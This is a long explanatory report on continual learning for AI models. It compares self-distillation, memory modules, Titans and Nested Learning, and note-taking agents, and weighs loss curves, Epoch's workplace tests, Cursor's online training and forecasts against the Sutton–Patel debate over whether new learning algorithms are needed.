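It is harder to build on what an adapter has learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Chan likewise lists LoRA among fixes that work for a single step but don't accumulate. If a company trains a separate adapter for each subject, something has to choose the right one for each question, and training one adapter does not improve the others.

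### Smaller steps and self-distillation

Distillation trains one model to copy another's predictions. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced a version, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has an advantage:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes its own answer to a question.
2. The teacher, a slowly changing copy of the student, receives the same question together with an expert's worked answer.
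3. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, typically by 1% or 5% of the difference.

Suppose that at one point in a chemistry answer, the student gives the correct next word a probability of 20%. The teacher, which has been given the solution, gives it 60%, so training moves the student's probability toward 60%. Where the two already agree, training changes little. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce the expert's text word for word, including phrases it would be unlikely to generate.

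Several studies concluded that learning from the model's own output prevents forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tested this by tuning both methods for two goals at once, the gain on the new subject and the average loss across nine earlier abilities, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The table gives the gain and the loss in percentage points.

| New subject | Ordinary fine-tuning: gain / loss | Self-distillation: gain / loss |
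|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Using software tools | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on the first two subjects. Self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points against 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning when losses were limited to 3 points. It was also less sensitive to the step size. With a well-chosen step size, ordinary fine-tuning taught a 7-billion-weight model all three subjects in turn without catastrophic forgetting, and the main findings held at 14 billion weights. These results are good evidence that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from the settings, since a smaller step size is only a tweak.

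The loss was mostly in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, while its scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly steady. This could mean that fine-tuning damages the ability to use knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Infinite Faculty reports similar findings in other networks, where researchers could often recover performance on an old task by retraining only the output layers.

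However, finding the good settings required testing the old abilities. On science questions, choosing the settings by the new task alone raised ordinary fine-tuning's score on that task by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on earlier abilities by another 7.1. Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved and how the training error changed, but neither predicted severe forgetting. Testing three kinds of ability instead of nine was enough to find the same settings, so the check takes a developer little effort.

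### Changing a small part of the model

Another way to limit damage is to put new knowledge in a small set of weights and leave the rest alone. One method, MEMIT, calculates changes to selected weights that alter specific facts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in a 6-billion-weight model when it made all the changes together, but that the same model began to forget catastrophically after about 1,400 edits made in sequence. A method that works on a large batch can thus fail when changes arrive over time, which is the situation that concerns Sutton and Javed.

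A separate memory module can also hold new knowledge. In the same paper, researchers attached a module with 0.5 billion weights to language models of various sizes and measured their perplexity on specialised text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model with 0.5 billion weights scored 4.06 with the module, while a model with 72 billion weights scored 5.85 without it. Adding the module to the larger model lowered its perplexity by 2.39.

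This is a large gain for a small addition, but the experiment added knowledge only once. Researchers have attached memories with up to 128 billion weights to models of at most 8 billion. They trained those memories with the model during pre-training, so the result provides little evidence about writing to a memory repeatedly after release.

### Titans and Nested Learning

Google researchers have built this kind of memory into the network's design. Transformer describes two of their proposals. Titans, from December 2024, places a small long-term memory module alongside a larger core model. During use, the core's weights stay fixed, but the module updates its own when it receives unexpected input. If a document reports that the 8:15 bus now leaves at 8:40, the module's prediction is wrong and its weights change, whereas a predictable sentence changes them little. The core can then draw on the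 module for information that no longer fits in its context.

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, divides a network's weights into fast and slow levels. The fast weights adapt immediately to new information, while the slow ones change little, which protects older knowledge. The idea resembles Anand and Precup's pair of fast and slow learners, but within one language model. HOPE, a model built this way, has versions with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights and beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

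Those benchmarks showed that HOPE forgot less, but did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to supply neatly prepared data and work out which parts of the model should update and when. A network with several learning systems is also hard to control, because nobody can easily tell which one caused a mistake.

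The objection is fair to the published evidence, but on the incremental view, forgetting a little less with each design may eventually be enough. Liu has since given that view some support. Liu and Chan were both invited speakers at *Continual Adaptation at Scale* (2026), a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In the talk *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?*, Liu reports that strong pre-trained models can reach theoretical upper bounds in continual learning. The upper bound is usually the accuracy of a model that trains on all the data at once. The talk's abstract gives no figures and its title is an open question, so it suggests how Liu's thinking has moved but doesn't provide a result others can check.

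Titans and Nested Learning are new algorithms by the earlier definition, since they change the rule for which weights are updated and when. They still use deep networks and may be the gradual progress that defenders of the incremental view expect. Neither has been tested on a long sequence of unrelated tasks at the scale of a commercial model.

### New subjects, changing facts and noisy signals

Most of these studies test one fix on one kind of new material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere, turned standard benchmarks into sequences of stages. After each stage they tested the model on all stages, which showed what it had forgotten and whether earlier learning helped with later tasks.

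GEPA and ACE leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions or notes. Ordinary fine-tuning learns from examples, as does a variant of SDFT whose teacher is the model from the previous stage. GRPO and SDPO are reinforcement learning methods that train the model to favour its better answers. Cartridges compresses documents into a small trainable memory, and In-place TTT temporarily updates a few weights for each input.

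The first test covered using software tools, then financial questions, then biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's level on all three. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The compression methods forgot less than the instruction-writing ones but learned little.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and a separate set that stayed the same. In the original version, GEPA learned the most new facts but lost some of the unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO was the best method that updated weights, ending 1.6 points above the untrained model on average while keeping the unchanged facts.

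Many of the supposed changes to facts were only changes in formatting, so the researchers filtered them out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then no longer damaged unchanged facts, but both it and ordinary fine-tuning learned almost none of the new ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, against 0.17 for the untrained model, which is a small gain on a test of 50 facts. The change in SDFT's result shows that noisy data can strongly affect findings about forgetting.

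In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports in order from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse because it often rewarded wrong reasoning that had reached the right answer by chance. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But each year's test had only 50 reports, and coin tosses would score 62% or more on a test that size about once in 17 tries.

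The last test was closest to real use. Agents carried out chains of dependent steps in a web version of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Notes written by ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. The 8-billion-weight model could not complete any chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of three-step chains but only 7% of ten-step ones.

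| Kind of change | Best results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | SDFT | Instruction-writing methods lost what they had gained |
| Changed facts | GRPO, and SDPO after cleaning | Most other methods barely learned the facts |
| Noisy yearly trends | SDFT, with Cartridges the steadiest | Reinforcement learning followed the noise |
| Chains of web tasks | Fine-tuning and written notes both helped | Success fell sharply with length |

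The best methods all used existing training rules or written notes, which supports the incremental view for short sequences. But the best method depended on the kind of change. A developer who knows what change is coming can choose a suitable method, but an agent in the world would not know in advance whether a surprising event was a new fact or noise.

The sequences were also very short. In the weight-updating tests, the model trained on 500 examples (about 16 updates) in each of three to six stages, while the *Nature* study used thousands of tasks. The benchmark therefore measures forgetting and quick adaptation but can't detect the slow loss of plasticity that Zyphra measured.

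### Can context protect the weights?

*In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (2025) found that models retained a task better when practice was spaced out within the context, up to an optimal interval, much as people do. The model loses these gains when the context ends, so in-context learning can't build lasting knowledge by itself.

Chan has proposed that context can make lasting updates safer. On this hypothesis, a model that reads its context well can tell more accurately which task or situation it is in, so training changes only the relevant weights. Chan presented tests of the hypothesis in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

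Suppose a model has learned London's bus timetables and is training on a page about Leeds. If the first lines make the city clear, the model's predictions will depend mostly on what it has learned about Leeds, and gradient descent will correct the weights responsible for that. Otherwise, the model will predict from what it has learned about buses in general, and gradient descent will alter weights that its London answers also depend on.

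If this holds up, it would favour the incremental view, because models that use context better would forget less when they train, without any new learning rule. The title states the conclusion, but the published abstract gives no model sizes, scores or comparison with replay, so Chan's results are weaker evidence so far than the experiments on replay and step sizes.

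## Deployed systems: frozen models with context, memory and periodic retraining

Researchers have not settled how a network should learn after release, but companies already sell AI systems. Nearly all of them sell frozen models, add memory aids and bring out a new version every few months. These products are much of the evidence for the incremental view, because they are the only systems in the dispute that people use for ordinary work on a large scale. But they run under conditions that no experimenter controls, so it is hard to tell why they succeed or fail.

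### What a frozen model can pick up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that in-context learning might be enough for what people want from continual learning. An experienced accountant who joins a new company already knows accounting and how to approach an unfamiliar problem, but doesn't know which clients pay late or who approves expenses. On the incremental view, pre-training gives a model the accounting, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of practice tasks teaches it to tackle unfamiliar problems. The model can then read the remaining local information in its context.

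This argument is compatible with the big world hypothesis because it requires only that the model has learned to learn from its context and that the local knowledge needed for the job fits in that context. General improvements can then wait for the next version of the model.

A simple sum makes the idea plausible. If an agent works mostly with text and takes in 30,000 tokens a day, a context of 15 million tokens lasts for

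15,000,000 / 30,000 = 500 days

Most people settle into a job well before that. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, so the agent would read about 70 pages a day and end with the equivalent of 117 books in context.

The arithmetic is correct, but 30,000 tokens a day is a modest amount. An agent that reads files, runs programs and tries several approaches might use 500,000 tokens on one task. At ten tasks a day, it would reach 15 million tokens in three days.

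Long contexts also take a lot of memory, since the model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. If these take 70 kilobytes per token, 15 million tokens need about a terabyte for one user. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, also takes about a terabyte, but that one copy can serve thousands of users at once.

### Notes, retrieval and the next version

Developers therefore keep only a small part of what the model reads. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a frozen model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the past but cannot form new memories and so relies on diaries and notebooks. A model's equivalents include retrieval, which searches stored documents and puts relevant passages into the context, and user profiles, which summarise earlier conversations. Coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session.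 When a context fills up, the system replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction.

Developers have also begun to train models to manage their own context. With Context-Folding, an agent opens a separate branch for each subtask and keeps only a summary once the subtask is done, which cuts the context it needs at any moment by a factor of ten.

Some supporters call this combination "prosaic continual learning", since it needs no theoretical breakthrough. Suppose an agent has a context of a million tokens and reserves half for the current task. After each task, it adds 1,000 tokens to its permanent notes and saves longer documentation on disk to look up when necessary. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half of the context in 50 days. By then its developers may have released a better model, which inherits and condenses the notes. If the agent writes only 1,000 tokens a day,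 it has room for 500 days of notes.

An agent that does ten tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each reads 5 million tokens. If it saves 10,000 tokens of notes, it keeps one token in 500 and has to choose which information to save. It can easily write down an instruction such as "Send Maria's reports in German", but a sense of which customer complaints are serious is harder to put into notes.

Supporters reply that developers can train models to write better notes. After finishing a task, a model would write notes for a fresh copy of itself, which would then attempt a mixture of similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would be the copy's score, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks would train the copy to ignore notes that don't apply. This requires no new learning rule, but it is a sketch, and experiments on existing methods have had mixed results. Written notes helped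 agents with chains of web tasks, while a method that rewrote its own instructions lost most of its gains on finance after moving on to biology.

A harder problem is whether notes can give the model an idea it lacks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. This is close to Sutton's argument about concepts. The next version of the model can fill the gap if its training data cover the missing idea. That is likely for a new field of published science but much less likely for a method that exists only inside one factory.

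### What frozen models achieved in 2026

Despite their limits, frozen models produced notable results this year. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw infers from labels on an OpenAI chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pre-training, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

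In mathematics at least, developers have got considerably more than PhD-level expertise out of frozen models. These results are evidence against Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital's hosts that it was weird to think developers could get PhD-level expertise out of something that no longer learns.

However, the results don't show whether a system can accumulate what it finds. Proving a theorem doesn't change a frozen model's weights, so the next user gets a model without the proof unless somebody puts the proof into the context or trains a later version on it. Human mathematicians, by contrast, usually get better at proving theorems by working through a long proof.

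### What the loss curves show about scaling

The incremental view also depends on scaling and gradual improvements continuing to produce gains, and two companies have recently published evidence on this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November, gives the pre-training results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own pre-training results, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The purpose of both papers was to discuss how laboratories might slow development for safety, but the figures are just as useful here.

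Both curves track loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80. That corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the correct token.

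OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. The typical probability assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

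Most of that improvement is recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year afterwards.

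It's not clear that this pace will last. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president described the model released around the turning point as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects a backlog of research. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

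Anthropic's curve gives some independent support for a real change, though a smaller one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both curves, puts the loss of the first Claude model at 0.313 in March 2023, that of Mythos Preview at 0.250 in April 2026, and that of an unreleased model at 0.225 in November. The loss therefore fell by 0.020 a year up to April and by 0.043 a year after that, about twice as fast. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

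However, pre-training accounts for only part of a model's capabilities. The table lists each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss on its company's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
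| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the companies mean little. The pattern within each company is clear. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, which raised the score by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pre-training.

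In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with public weights and the same pre-training loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best public models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

Larger training runs do not explain all of the recent progress either. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which is less than outsiders had assumed (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan attributes much of the improvement to better algorithms. That supports the incremental view's claim about gradual changes to training more than its claim about size. But the improvement shouldn't all be counted against Sutton, because the companies haven't published what they changed. Outsiders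 can't tell how much came from better data and settings and how much, if any, came from a different rule for updating weights.

Sutton has said that language models would eventually reach the limits of the internet's text. The curves are good evidence that this hasn't happened yet, but they provide no evidence about learning after release. Loss on a fixed sample measures what a model knew when pre-training ended, so a model that could learn after release and one that couldn't might have the same loss.

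### Epoch's test on its own work

Benchmarks mostly consist of short tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and graders held them to the same standards as a colleague. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

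A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

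Sutton and Javed would predict some of this. Javed told Sequoia's hosts that today's systems entirely lack the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them, and Sutton has said that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output. A model that keeps its first draft because it can't identify the draft's flaws fits both criticisms.

But the test wasn't designed to find out whether frozen weights caused the models' weaknesses. Epoch's employees have had months or years to learn what their colleagues consider a good chart or an interesting question, while the models came to each task without that history. The weaknesses might come from never having worked at Epoch, from being unable to learn from such work, or from training that rewards finishing over revising. Each would need a different remedy, and only the inability to learn would call for a new learning algorithm.

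If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points between October and November because the company released a new version, without any model learning on the job at Epoch. OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%. Replacing models regularly can thus bring large gains on an office's work without the model ever practising there, though one pair of tests is weak evidence of a trend.

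### Models that learn from their users

A few products go further and update the model's weights based on what users do. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Each suggestion gives the company feedback, because the programmer either accepts it or keeps typing.

Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a certain suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

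0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 25%. Reinforcement learning with these rewards teaches the model to make better suggestions and to show none when it has nothing useful.

This kind of training works best on data from the current version, since people's responses to an old model are a poor guide to the new one. Cursor's cycle, which Behdin and colleagues put at 1.5 to 2 hours, is short enough to keep the data current. Cursor reported in September 2025 that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, while the share of suggestions that programmers accepted was 28% higher in relative terms. Javed believes that Cursor has also updated Composer, its model for larger coding jobs, with data from its use.

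The method depends on having many users. Suppose programmers accept 30% of suggestions, and Cursor wants to measure that rate to within one percentage point. It needs about 8,400 responses, because smaller samples vary too much by chance. One programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would take six weeks to provide them, while a hundred thousand such programmers would take less than a minute.

Javed objects that this helps the average user, not any particular one. Huang asked whether the obstacle to personal learning was a missing algorithm or just infrastructure and privacy. Javed said the gap was absolutely algorithmic, because one user's data stream can't supply the large batches that protect Cursor's models.

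The six-week figure exaggerates the difficulty of learning from an individual user, though. It applies to a small improvement in a noisy average, and many personal lessons are large and clear. At a normal acceptance rate, a programmer would reject ten suggestions in a row by chance less than 3% of the time, so ten straight rejections of suggestions that use a certain library are enough to learn from. The hard part is updating the weights using only ten examples without damaging the model's other abilities, which is the problem that Javed and Sutton want new algorithms to solve.

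A frozen model can handle this case more simply, with a note such as "don't use this library". A model can't learn a new skill from a note, but a programmer's preferences are usually easy to put into words. Javed's argument is therefore stronger for skills people have but can't describe, such as a surgeon's touch or an experienced editor's ear.

Personal weights would also be expensive to run. Separate copies of a model can't process many users' requests together the way one shared model can, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out. A trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, so copies for 100,000 users would need 100,000 terabytes. Small add-ons such as LoRA adapters would need far less storage, but they have the limits found in the experiments on forgetting. Even a perfect learning algorithm would not remove most of this expense unless it confined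 each user's changes to a small part of the network.

Sutton expects agents to share what they learn, but warns that an agent absorbing knowledge from many copies of itself could take in something that changes it for the worse. "You can lose your mind this way," he told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. Cursor can guard against this by testing each version before release, but agents that learned separately and merged their weights would need some other check.

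### Can a language model be a starting point?

Patel's 2025 interview with Sutton contains the most direct argument over whether today's models provide a foundation for learning from experience. Patel argued that they do, because imitating human text gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. In statistical terms, the model supplies a prior, an initial belief that experience then corrects.

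Sutton rejected this because a prior has to be a guess about something that can be true or false. A belief about the best chess move is a prior because winning defines the best move, and experience can show that the belief was wrong. A language model learns what a person would say next. Nothing in that task makes one reply right and another wrong, so in Sutton's view what the model learns is not a prior. He added that people's words are only indirect evidence about the world, and that predicting what people would say is different from predicting what will happen.

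Patel answered that a model can predict what happens next, since anyone can ask it how a user will respond. Sutton granted that the model would answer well, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user did something else, and wouldn't change in response. Patel then pointed to models that work through a mathematics problem, notice that an approach is failing and start again. Sutton did not accept that this was the kind of change he meant.

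Models do change after a surprise within a conversation, as Patel's example shows, so Sutton's claim that they don't is too strong. The frozen network that tracked bus delays also changed its estimate every day while its weights stayed fixed. Sutton's claim is true of the weights, which are the same after a conversation as before it. He and Patel partly meant different things by "change".

A priori, Patel seems to have the stronger argument once reinforcement learning is added. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, with 50 possible choices at each step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10³⁴ attempts, so it never gets a reward and never learns. A model that has learned by imitation to choose correctly 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), so it gets rewards and can improve. The reward defines the right action, which nothing in pre-training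 did, and the imitated knowledge is a guess at that action. Developers already train models this way, adding the reward after pre-training.

Sutton said that, in principle, there is never any reason why starting with human knowledge has to be bad, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that researchers become psychologically attached to the human knowledge and then lose to methods that scale better. The historical pattern is real, and AlphaZero's success without human games is the best-known case, but it doesn't prove that a language model can't be a useful starting point. Sutton's own plan to copy experienced agents would also start a new agent with knowledge it did not acquire itself.

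They also disagreed about people. Patel wanted to understand what makes people special, since no animal can go to the moon. Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel then described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how Arctic hunters learn to catch seals. The process has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so the young have to copy their elders first and adjust later. Sutton agreed with the account but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. Neither analogy settles what a machine needs, since some things that are hard for animals are easy for machines, and vice versa.

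Patel and Sutton were closer to agreement about learning at work than they sounded. Patel said that people become useful in a job by absorbing an enormous amount of context about the company and its clients. Sutton said that this was the big world hypothesis, because nobody could have put all of those details into the agent in advance. Sutton would store them in the weights and a supporter of prosaic continual learning would store them in notes, but both accept that the agent has to acquire them after release.

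### Why mathematics may be a special case

Patel asked why reinforcement learning on top of language models couldn't spread from mathematics to everything else, given that such models had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is a matter of computation, much like planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He added that a system looking for a proof has a goal, which he said language models in general lack. He later gave Sequoia's hosts the same reason for not counting theorem provers as systems that learn a model of their world.

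The difference limits how widely the results of 2026 apply. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however impressive, is produced in a setting where the rules never change and the checker never errs. None of the reasons Behdin and colleagues gave for continual learning, such as worn joints or changing tastes, applies there. Epoch's tests also fit Sutton's distinction, because the models did worst by human standards on work that has no checker.

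The distinction is less clean than Sutton made it. No fixed rules determine which lemma to try, yet models have clearly learned something about that choice from experience. Programming also sits between the two. Tests can check whether code runs, but a good design depends on what other programmers will find easy to change. Patel said that coding models had been getting steadily better at design, in ways that developers find satisfying. Sutton replied that nothing in gradient descent makes a network choose a solution that generalises well, and that people try different things until they find something that does. That may be how it happens, but the incremental view also expects progress to happen this way, provided people can keep doing it successfully.

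### What use alone cannot settle

Nobody has built an agent with new learning algorithms on a scale that would allow a fair comparison with these systems. The leading models have had years of investment and billions of user requests, while the published successes of per-weight step sizes involve networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights. If frozen models do a job well, new algorithms aren't necessary for that job, but we still don't know how much better or cheaper an agent that learned from experience would have been. Nor does a frozen model's failure at a job show that an agent with new algorithms would succeed.

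Companies also change many things at once. A new version may have more pre-training, more reinforcement learning, a longer context and better notes, and outsiders see only the combined result. Sutton made a related complaint to Patel, calling language models a poor way to do science because they are "so uncontrolled". He said they are trained on so much text that nobody knows what it included, so a correct answer may reflect good generalisation or just similar text in the training data.

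The evidence also depends on which tasks people give models. People use models for work the models can do, and stop when the results disappoint. Successes therefore come mostly from tasks that suit a frozen model, such as writing code from a clear description. Ordinary use produces the fewest records of tasks that a worker gets better at over months of practice, which are the tasks on which the two views differ most.

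## Forecasts on record and tests that could decide

Nobody has built an agent with new learning rules at scale, so companies' use of frozen models can't show how one would perform. People on both sides have made predictions, and some are now old enough to check. But few predictions included both a date and a measure, so they are a weak guide. Tests that both sides accept in advance would be a better guide.

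### How the forecasts fared

Transformer collected most of the forecasts in the table. Amodei gave his on the Big Technology Podcast (2025). Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton gave his in a speech on 19 July.

| Who | When | Forecast | Standing on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | The lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem" that will last for years | Right so far |
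| Dario Amodei | July 2025 | The problem is easier than it seems | Open, since he gave no deadline |
| Nathan Lambert, AI researcher | August 2025 | Scaling will produce something "indistinguishable" from human learning "for free" | Not yet |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | Late 2025 | Agreed with Patel | Right so far |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026 | Probably wrong |
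| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI | By January 2026 | "Three or four or five" big papers away | Too early to check |
| Richard Sutton | July 2026 | Artificial general intelligence may take 5, 10 or even 20 years | Too early to check |

Amodei compared continual learning to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until developers applied reinforcement learning and let models write down their working. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that scale and a slightly different way of thinking would solve continual learning too. He suggested two nested loops, with an agent learning within a task in the inner loop and across tasks in the outer one. "A slightly different way of thinking" is vague enough to cover almost any eventual solution, including Sutton's.

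His fallback argument has held up better. He imagined a Nobel prize winner who could never read a new textbook, and said 10 million such people would still make many breakthroughs in biology. The mathematical results that models with frozen weights produced in 2026 support this for at least one field. He also said nothing prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. At the 70 kilobytes per token assumed earlier, that would take about nine terabytes per user.

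Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left. If "solved" means that one user can teach a model a skill from a single stream without damaging its other abilities, as Javed wants, no product is known to do it. The forecast looks better under a looser definition. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that memory and long contexts would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", and written notes have already helped agents with chains of web tasks. Even with notes, the agents failed at more than half of the three-step chains, though the leading models would probably do better.

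Lambert's forecast concerns behaviour, so it could come true without any change to a model's weights. It hasn't come true yet, judging by Epoch's November test, in which no model met the standard for employees on any task. The "for free" part of the forecast also looks doubtful, because developers now train models specifically to manage their own context.

Patel predicted that AI would not soon learn on the job as well as a person, and gave 2032 as his median date. That prediction has held for 18 months. He also claimed that the lack of this ability is a major bottleneck, which is harder to reconcile with how much people pay for frozen models. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress is unusually fast, had forecast $38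 billion for the largest AI company. Both of Patel's claims could still be right if a model that learned on the job would be worth far more than a frozen one.

Karpathy's position is between the two views. He expects a major update to the algorithms of language models, but not their replacement. Nobody can know how many more papers are needed until the problem is solved.

Sutton's range is too wide to test soon, and he conceded in the same speech that nobody can build OaK immediately. He gave Sequoia Capital's hosts a more specific forecast, saying the lab hopes to have "massively superior" continual deep learning in the next couple of years. That means roughly late 2028, but he didn't define "superior".

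### How much weight expert judgement deserves

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

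In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

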